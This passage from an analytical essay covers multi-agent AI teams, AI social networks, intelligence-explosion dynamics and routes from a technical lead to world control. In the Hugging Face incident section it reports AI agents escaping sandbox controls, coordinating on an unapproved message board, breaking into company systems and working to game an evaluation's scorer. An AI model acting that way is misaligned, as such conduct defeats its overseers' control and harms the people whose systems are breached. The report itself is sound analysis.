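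Kim, Lai and colleagues also trained a small model on these puzzles, rewarding it for correct answers and for using the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and it began to question itself and consider conflicting views more often, although it wasn't rewarded for doing either. In another experiment, some models first studied solutions written as dialogues, and others studied solutions written as monologues. After 40 steps of training, those that had studied dialogues solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles, and the others solved 28 per cent. With a different small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. But the first model eventually did as well without studying dialogues, so for that model the dialogues mainly made learning faster.

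Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models. In the discussion of their results, Kim, Lai and colleagues say only that this structure explains a substantial part of the advantage. They don't take a position on whether the models' reasoning is a debate among simulated people or one mind imagining a debate.

Either way, the study provides little evidence about groups of separate agents. Working in a group is difficult because agents have to summarise what they know in messages and decide which strangers to trust, and the voices in a single model's reasoning never have to do either. The result may even count against using separate agents, because a developer has less reason to pay for several if one model can get most of the benefit of a debate by arguing with itself.

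### Which tasks gain from more agents

The most careful comparison of teams with single agents is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers together.
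- In a centralised team, one agent divides up the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with each other.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the agents talk among themselves.

Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so the single agent had more rounds of reasoning than each member of a team. This makes the test demanding for teams, because a team of three has to do better than one copy of its model that can think for three times as long.

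The table gives, to the nearest whole number, the average percentage of tasks completed by single agents and by two of the four kinds of team.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
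| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Teams performed much better than single agents in financial analysis and much worse in Minecraft. Decentralised teams did slightly better in web research (35 per cent) and office work (66 per cent). Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change relative to a single agent was −0.3 per cent. The small differences in the software and command-line rows mean little, because each model attempted only 20 tasks of each kind.

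Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news and regulatory decisions while another reads company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. A single agent has to do this work in sequence and tends to run out of budget before it has looked at everything. Making a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, involves looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used up computing that the task needed.

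Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This pattern held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set on the software and command-line tasks. It is the most reliable result in the study, but it has an exception in office work, where decentralised teams did better than single agents even though single agents already completed 63 per cent of the work.

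### How errors spread

Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause, not how many more answers are wrong. The teams fail only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. If a single agent fails half its tasks, a team that fails 1.2 times as many fails 60 per cent.

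Teams of AI agents that checked each other's work, either through a coordinator or in debate, made 23 per cent fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and 31 per cent fewer in financial analysis. Centralised teams, which used a coordinator, were especially good at remembering facts they had already established. Teams whose members worked independently made slightly more factual errors than single agents, because nobody compared the answers before they were combined.

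That makes the independent teams a poor test of working separately. The agents didn't even vote, so the others could not outvote one agent's mistake. Independent teams that voted might have done better than the table suggests.

More checking also takes more turns. A single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules, also made the most coordination errors, such as misreading a message or doing another agent's job.

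### How many agents are useful

Most of the teams in these experiments had three or four agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that the number of turns a team needs rises with the number of agents to the power of about 1.7, so doubling the team more than triples the turns. With a fixed budget, each agent soon has little left for its own work as the team grows. They also tested teams of up to nine agents with two of Google's models. The weaker model did best with seven agents, and decentralised teams of the stronger model did best with fewer.

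*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams of agents building web applications. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. This measure doesn't show whether larger teams built better applications, which might justify the extra processing.

Kim, Gu and colleagues tested whether groups need diversity, as defenders of distributed intelligence often say, by mixing different models on web research. Centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than centralised teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their strongest member. In centralised teams, capable workers helped more than a capable coordinator. These results are closer to Bates and Gupta's view of human groups than to Woolley's, though they come from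 one kind of task and from models that may make many of the same mistakes.

### A social network of AI agents

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment on each other's posts. It opened in January 2026 and soon had more than a million registered agents. Evans and colleagues call it one of the "embryonic glimpses" of a future in which billions of minds interact.

Li and colleagues tested whether this population was collectively intelligent by posting tasks on Moltbook from accounts that looked like ordinary agents. The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems. The discussions reached the right answer 0.14 per cent of the time. Many agents on the platform run on GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 7 per cent and almost 16 per cent correctly when working alone.

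The main reason is that 98.4 per cent of the questions received no comments. Of the 35 that did, the discussions got three right, while GPT-5.2 working alone got five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. These numbers are too small to show that discussion made the agents worse. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant. Li and colleagues also gave the comments to nine models as hints, after removing any that contained an answer. Three models improved and five got worse.

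Two easier tests had similar results. In one, a post asked a school arithmetic question and other accounts supplied the necessary facts in separate comments. Of 103 such posts, 93 received no reply from ordinary agents. When agents tried to solve the problem, they were right 11 times out of 12. In the other test, agents only had to read a number and write the next one in a sequence. Of 50 posts, 35 received no reply. The other 15 received 17 replies, of which only six were correct.

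Li and colleagues conclude that size alone does not make a population collectively intelligent. Their evidence supports this, but it measures willingness to take part more than ability. Nobody had given the agents a reason to answer exam questions from strangers, and people scrolling through a social network would probably ignore such questions too. But participation was low across the whole platform, not only on the test posts. Discussions rarely went beyond a single round of replies, even under popular posts.

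### Whether the shape of the network is to blame

Lu and colleagues studied the same platform, Moltbook, and found that 93.5 per cent of posts received no reply. They attribute this to a few very active agents attracting comments from many others who hardly talk to each other, which makes the discussion closer to a broadcast than a group conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how equally members take part, Moltbook scored 0.41 and people meeting face to face at a conference scored 0.69. It is also unclear how much of the activity came from independent agents, because two-thirds of the accounts showed at least one sign of being part of a coordinated group of fake accounts.

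Lu and colleagues ran 1,040 simulations to test whether the pattern of interaction affects how a norm spreads through a population of simple programs. When the programs met in pairs, a norm that 5 per cent held at the start spread to about 91 per cent. When they met in threes and followed the majority, there was a tipping point that did not exist for pairs. A norm that started with 5 per cent almost died out, but one that started with 15 per cent spread to 97 per cent.

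This result about how norms spread only weakly supports the paper's larger claim. A norm can spread without making anyone better at solving problems, and a false belief can spread the same way. In these simulations, pairs were also much better than groups at spreading an idea that started with few supporters.

Lu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 22 language models and found that their measure of equal participation was almost identical for all of them. That isn't surprising, since the researchers had fixed who could talk to whom. But under the same conditions, the share of agents that adopted the norm ranged from almost none with one model to almost all with others. Lu and colleagues conclude that the connections between agents limit collective behaviour more than the agents' own abilities do, but these differences suggest that the choice of model also matters a great deal.

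### The Hugging Face incident

Agents ignored each other on Moltbook, but they cooperated extensively during a test at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was evaluating several models' cybersecurity skills with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

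*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which AI agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, although each was supposed to be working in its own isolated environment. All three are outside researchers whom OpenAI allowed to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

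noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives further figures from the report. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, an average of almost 60 each, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Their apparent motive was to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Greenblatt's summary fits this: the agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Not every agent joined in. A passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes one that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

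The incident is strong evidence that current agents can organise themselves on a large scale without being told to. Unlike agents on Moltbook, the agents involved had a common problem and a reason to read each other's findings about it. That may explain the difference better than the number of agents or the shape of the network.

The Hugging Face attack is much weaker evidence that the group was more capable than its best member, because nobody gave one agent the same total computing power and a week to attempt the same thing. The findings about motive also depend on what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The researchers had only six days at OpenAI, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13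 July. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* says that OpenAI traced the behaviour to more than two months before the attack.

The incident also shows that a company can own a system without controlling it. OpenAI owned the models and had set up the evaluation, but for several days hundreds of its agents pursued a plan that nobody at the company had chosen. Pursuing a better score was apparently enough to lead them to do this, without any larger ambition.

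### What more capable agents might change

Current groups of AI agents pass the formal test of collective intelligence on some tasks, such as financial analysis, when people design the team, but fail it on tasks where each step depends on the previous one. Better models could improve or worsen these results.

If a new model completes 80 per cent of the financial tasks alone, a team can add little and may get in the way. But the developer can then give the model harder tasks that it completes only 20 per cent of the time, and a team might help again. The 45 per cent rule may therefore describe which tasks are worth giving to a team at a particular time, rather than a level of ability beyond which teams become useless. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that the same kinds of team tended to do best with newer models left out of their main experiments. But none of the models they tested outperforms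 human experts in nearly every field, so the results can't show whether the rule would hold for a system that did.

Cost will probably become less of an obstacle. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold every year. At that rate, a hybrid team that takes six times as many turns as a single agent would cost as much in about 16 months as the single agent does today. The single agent would also become cheaper, so falling costs don't make teams the better choice, but they do make teams affordable when finishing sooner matters more than saving money.

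Agents may also stop communicating in words. Much of what a team loses is lost when one agent compresses its knowledge into a message for another. Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that models could share their internal activity directly, which might change the results these researchers found. Agents connected this way would be more like the voices inside one reasoning model, so we could learn more about them from studies of debate within a model than we can about today's teams.

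The largest gap in the evidence is between teams of nine and populations of a million. If the formula for turns held for a million agents, they would need about 60 billion turns to finish one task, so no sensible developer would organise them that way. The formula describes small teams and is almost no guide to a large organisation with departments and managers, which a collective superintelligence would probably need.

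The important question for an intelligence explosion is how well AI research divides among agents. Testing 100 small changes to a training method is like financial analysis, because different agents can test different changes at the same time. A series of experiments in which each depends on the previous result is more like building the wall in Minecraft. None of the six sets of tasks measures how much of AI research is of each kind, so we can't use them to estimate how much a project would gain from running a million copies of its best model.

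## Would an intelligence explosion happen in one project or in many

A company that automated its AI research might pull far ahead of its rivals, or the rivals might automate theirs too and stay close behind. The outcome depends mostly on whether each improvement brings the next one sooner, and on how quickly followers can copy the leader. Several developers were automating their research in 2026, so for now there are many projects. But if progress accelerates, a lead of a few months will give a much larger advantage than it does today.

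### What Hanson and Yudkowsky predicted

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several weeks on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, about whether the changes brought by AI would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. Both expected these changes to be extremely fast.

Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to happen in one project. He thought intelligence depends on a few deep insights into how minds work, and that a small team could find them. The team's program would then improve its own design, and he thought it might go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours, before anyone else could catch up. This process is called recursive self-improvement, a term that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with popularizing.

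He compared this to the first nuclear reactor. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod until each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction grew by itself. If the number had stayed slightly below one, the reaction would have died out. An AI project might seem to make ordinary progress until it crossed a similar threshold.

Hanson expected growth to spread over many firms. He thought most of a mind's ability comes from a huge store of knowledge and many modest techniques, more than any single team could produce. Firms that traded and copied improvements would therefore outgrow a firm that worked alone. He still expected growth to be fast. In *Economics of the Singularity*, an article from the same year, he estimated that a jump in growth like those that came with farming and industry would cut the world economy's doubling time from roughly fifteen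 years to between a week and a month. He thought the most likely cause was computer emulations of human brains.

### How the two predictions have held up

Yudkowsky claimed some support for his view in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself and within days surpassed the version that had beaten a world champion. AlphaGo Zero used one fairly simple design and no human games. Hanson replied that success at one narrow game is weak evidence about systems with broad abilities.

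Language models support Yudkowsky on some points and Hanson on others. Models with one general design can write programs, translate and answer legal questions, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. But these models got most of their knowledge from text that billions of people wrote, and Genewein and colleagues report that gains in algorithmic efficiency have come largely from accumulating many small changes. Developers also copy each other's methods and buy chips from the same suppliers, much as Hanson expected.

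Yudkowsky and Hanson were both wrong about who would build the leading AI systems. A small team of the kind Yudkowsky expected could not pay for the computing, and nobody has built the human brain emulations Hanson expected. A few very large companies lead instead. This doesn't settle the debate, because Yudkowsky's prediction is about what happens once AI systems do most of the research themselves.

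AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will exist before AI that is excellent at it. He concluded that the transition should be gradual enough for people to see it coming. That would give competitors time to respond, but gradual progress can still be dangerous. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term".

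### When progress accelerates

Part of this disagreement is about the value of r, the returns to research. This is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Here, output is the quality of AI software, which we can measure by how much computing power it saves.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do each month rises in proportion to the quality of the software. We can then work out how the time for each doubling changes:

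1. Doubling cumulative research multiplies quality by 2^r.
2. Doubling quality therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much cumulative research.
3. So each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it.
4. The AI systems now work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling.
5. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If r is 1, the extra difficulty and the extra speed cancel out, and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Yudkowsky's 1996 series, in which every doubling took half as long as the last, assumes that research never gets harder, which makes r infinite.

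### What a three-month lead becomes

Two projects follow the same curve, but one starts three months before the other. Each project's first doubling takes six months, so the leader is about half a doubling ahead when the follower starts, whatever the value of r. The table shows what happens by the time the follower has completed ten doublings.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time the follower takes | Leader's advantage |
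|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | 0.03 doublings (2 per cent) |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 0.5 doublings (41 per cent) |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years 2 months | 1.6 doublings (3.1 times as good) |

The follower is always three months behind, but the amount of progress made in three months changes. If r were 0.7, Hanson would be right about the gap in progress, which would almost disappear. If r were 1.2, the gap would keep growing. The leader's curve would become vertical after 55 months, when the follower would have completed 25 doublings and, according to the formula, would be infinitely far behind.

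No project could get infinitely far ahead because, as Ord points out, each new AI system takes time to make. If training a new model always took three months, the follower would always be one model behind, and the leader's advantage would be whatever one new model adds. That could still be a large advantage, but Yudkowsky's outcome requires either very large gains from each model or much shorter training times.

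### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes equal resources, but a project with many more chips can start late and still take the lead. Suppose the follower starts in month three with twice as much computing power and can therefore do research twice as fast. It completes its first doubling in three months instead of six, catches up with the leader in month six, and is ahead after that.

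Computing power may also limit how fast software can improve, since researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. Chan and colleagues report that a software-driven explosion would be impossible if these experiments needed proportionally more computing power as the leading models grew. It is unclear whether they do. Small experiments already predict some results at larger scales, and AI researchers might learn to predict more of them.

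Copying would narrow the gap between the leading project and its followers. If followers could reproduce every advance within two months, the leader would never be more than two months ahead, however much earlier it had started. Theft could close the gap immediately, because a thief who took the leader's model would get the results of all its past research. But to keep up afterwards, the thief would need enough chips to run the model as a research workforce.

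The example also treats r as fixed and the same for both projects. If r fell from 1.2 to 0.7 as the easier improvements ran out, each doubling would start to take longer than the last. Once a doubling took six months, a three-month lead would again equal half a doubling. A project that wanted to keep its advantage would have to use it before then, perhaps to buy up the supply of chips.

### Three types of intelligence explosion

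AI systems could improve hardware as well as software. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do everything needed to make more chips, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories.

They expect the loop in software research to start first, followed by chip research and then chip production. AI companies know their own work well and have plenty of data on it, which makes software research easier to automate. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices. Chip production also needs advanced robots.

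If the software loop is strong enough, it can drive an explosion on its own. An AI-technology explosion also needs the chip technology loop, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops.

| Type | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50 per cent | 12 factors of ten |
| AI-technology | Many months to make a new stock of chips | 75 per cent | 18 factors of ten |
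| Full-stack | Years to build chip factories | 90 per cent | 23 factors of ten |

These are rough estimates, and the probabilities ignore regulation and war. The study's summary gives 13 factors of ten for software instead of 12. A thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently been enough for a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the software figure allows about four such jumps. If solar panels in space captured all the sun's energy, a full-stack explosion could gain another 9 factors of ten.

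Davidson and colleagues are most confident about the full-stack type because robots that can build everything in the supply chain can also build more robots. Doubling the number of robots then doubles output, or more than doubles it if the robots also improve their own design. The evidence on software is weaker. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for r in software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, when thinking is the only research input counted.

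The first explosion might be small. In Davidson and colleagues' bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold before progress slows. Further acceleration has to wait for chips, so trailing projects would have time to catch up. In their rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in making chips. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology are not enough, and progress accelerates only as the whole industry grows.

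Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* puts the chance that a software explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60 per cent, and more than ten years at about 20 per cent. In the paper's online discussion, a commenter objected that half the inputs to one of the main estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess. The percentages reflect the forecasters' beliefs and shouldn't be read as measurements.

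### Why software would concentrate power most

A software explosion needs only the chips and algorithms that already exist, so whoever owned the most chips and the best algorithms could start first and go fastest. Davidson and colleagues think the explosion would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the computing power and most of the leading developers. If the leader pulled far enough ahead, one country or even one company could end up with most of the power.

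An AI-technology explosion would also depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands that make chips or chipmaking machines. These companies could slow it by refusing to cooperate. A full-stack explosion would also need mines, power stations and construction on a huge scale. China and the Gulf states could contribute a great deal to a full-stack explosion, so Davidson and colleagues expect this type to spread power most widely.

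This is a good argument that no single company could carry out the later stages alone, at least at first. But the full-stack type spreads power only if nobody has already gained too much of it. If the software explosion comes first, the company that leads it may negotiate with its suppliers from a much stronger position, because it might be able to offer them technology they cannot get elsewhere or find ways to do without them.

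It also spreads power among countries more than among people. Davidson and colleagues suggest that authoritarian governments may have an advantage in a full-stack explosion, because they can build quickly and make their citizens save more. If ten countries took part and all were dictatorships, ten people would be in charge.

### How much AI research is automated

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote their own code and documents until 2023, then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 used coding agents that could write whole files. Chan and colleagues report that by May 2026 AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic approved, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent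 in August.

OpenAI's figures show a similar change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

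These numbers measure how much the companies use AI, not how much it speeds up their research. Researchers at Anthropic said that AI made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high. A more direct measure compares decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, made better decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models.

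AI systems still fail at some parts of AI R&D. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 cannot complete some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can do in hours or days. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare current agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but reaches only the low fruit. If every company's agents can do the same easier tasks, followers keep up easily, and the lead goes to whichever company has better ways of doing the harder ones.

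Once AI systems match the best researchers, the number of researchers will rise suddenly. OpenAI alone can generate around 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and AI agents have used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person up to a working day. Chan and colleagues divide the first number by the second to get 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if they allow for a tenfold error either way. They assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

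Any rival with similar computing power could have a similar workforce. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each major American laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two of 2026.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if developers added no more people or chips. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, and the effect of more efficient algorithms on capability. Progress accelerates if the product is greater than one.

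The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to measure capability. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. If the returns to research equal one, that gain has to increase research effort by the same factor, or about 15 per cent per point.

They then compare this threshold with what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 when coding agents were new. If researchers did become four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent, which is below the threshold of 15 per cent. The true figure is probably lower. To reach the threshold, researchers would have needed to become about nine times as productive.

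The conclusion depends heavily on the first quantity. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which gives a return of one. But they also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the same growth in inputs, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9 per cent. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on the calculation, call it "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

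Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, use estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. In two of the three, the 90 per cent range includes values below 1. If the central estimates held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast in about 17 months.

That calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast at that moment. This is surprising because Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the speed-up would take about 23 months. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly too. Some of the progress attributed to research may have come from that growth, in which case the true r is lower.

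Developers might not notice when the feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the neutron count in Fermi's reactor. When the number is above one, each improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to keep the process going. The number can pass one before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below one. A company could therefore be the first to pass one without its rivals or the public knowing.

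Forecasters disagree about when an intelligence explosion might happen. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists in its references a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

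### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad's main objection is that research gets harder as it advances, but his own figures on chips show that this need not prevent acceleration. Over the period they cover, capacity doubled 21 or 22 times while research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which is an r of about 5.

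Davidson and colleagues reach the same figure from historical data. If the number of chip researchers had grown as fast as the capacity of their chips, progress would have sped up enormously, even though each step was harder than the last. The historical inputs include equipment as well as thinking, so r for thinking alone would be lower, but it could be much lower and still be above one.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to model training. If training consisted of two processes that used equal amounts of computing power, and AI agents could improve only one of them, training would become at most twice as efficient. Progress would seem to take off and then stall.

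In reply, Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davidson, Basil Halperin and others, which found that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion if AI systems take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. That study covers hardware as well as software. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. Thorstad's objection is therefore not decisive, but the bottlenecks may not disappear in time.

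Physical limits would eventually end any acceleration, but even a brief one could affect whether an intelligence explosion happens in one project or many. With r at 1.2, ten doublings would turn a three-month head start into a threefold advantage, using only a quarter of the room for software improvement that Davidson and colleagues estimate.

### How far behind the followers are

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report widespread use of AI in their research. Google says its staff use it, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or generating research ideas. If one of these companies fully automated its research first, the others would probably have automated much of theirs. This outcome would be closer to Hanson's prediction than to Yudkowsky's, although Hanson expected far more than a few companies to take part.

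Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not far behind either. A May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson, which Chan and colleagues cite, puts them four months behind the best closed models. At the recent pace, algorithms become about 1.9 times as efficient in four months. If progress were ten times as fast, that figure would be nearly 500. Open models could therefore fall much further behind in ability even if the gap stayed at four months.

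The lag could also get longer, because a company that kept its best model for its own research would give rivals less to copy. Comparisons between models usually cover released models. OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. A group that downloaded an open model would also need an enormous number of chips to run millions of copies of it as researchers.

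Money could widen or narrow the gap between the leading developer and its followers. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help build the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their analysis and note that even small differences in technical skill could become large differences in capability and power. But they report that outside investment pays for most of the developers' spending, so investors could keep a promising follower competing for some time.

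Governments could also decide how many projects there are. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing ways to slow automated AI research, but warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that states should spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries before an explosion begins, while no project is far enough ahead to refuse.

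## From a technical lead to world control

A project could come out of an intelligence explosion far ahead of its rivals and still not control the world. Its owners would have to want control, and they would have to turn better software into weapons, wealth or influence before other states caught up or attacked. A country is much more likely to manage this than a company, but even a country would face nuclear weapons, slow manufacturing and rivals who copy its inventions. If it succeeded, AI might keep it in power far longer than any past empire.

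### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the start of this process a decisive strategic advantage and the end a singleton. In his 2014 book, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technology and other resources are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A singleton is a world order with one decision-making body at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that this body can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and who holds which territory.

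A decisive strategic advantage and a singleton can each exist without the other. A state might have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it, and the world's governments could form a singleton by peacefully merging into a federation, even if none of them had an advantage over the rest.

Bostrom writes that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral". A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. It doesn't need a government. Bostrom would also count a world in which all advanced societies held the same basic values, or one in which nearly everyone followed a moral code that favoured those who obeyed it. A singleton can also contain many independent agents with different aims, as a liberal democracy does.

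Any singleton can solve problems that require the whole world to coordinate, such as ending an arms race. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form one eventually. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. The trend is less clear for nations, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom also expects surveillance and AI to make a singleton easier to create, although cryptography may make some kinds harder.

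### The argument in four premises

The argument that an intelligence explosion could end in one actor ruling the world has four premises:

1. One project gains a large lead in AI capability.
2. The lead converts into economic or military power.
3. Rivals cannot stop the project in time.
4. The people or systems in charge of the project choose to use their power.

If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 24 per cent chance. Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still think world control unlikely. But a very large lead would make the second and third premises much more likely, so the conclusion depends heavily on the first.

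### How long a lead would have to be

Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on the returns to research and on copying, but its effect also depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one actor could gain a decisive advantage even if AI changed the world over several years. He was responding to the view that many projects would stay close together and that coalitions would form against the leader.

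He restated his reasoning in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He thinks that since the industrial revolution, a technological lead of 30 years has probably been enough to dominate one's rivals. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. Technology companies quite often have leads of that length.

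The review also explains a mistake in Kokotajlo's original argument. If a leader gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from research that everyone can read, faster progress also helps its rivals, and its lead in months shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still thought, though he had no data for the figure, that a company starting with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research would probably have enough.

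People often cite Christiano's work against such scenarios, but in a passage quoted in the review he accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might take over its government instead of fighting it.

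### From better software to military power

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner treats the second premise as nearly certain. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Superintelligence would certainly help design weapons, but a military advantage also depends on building them.

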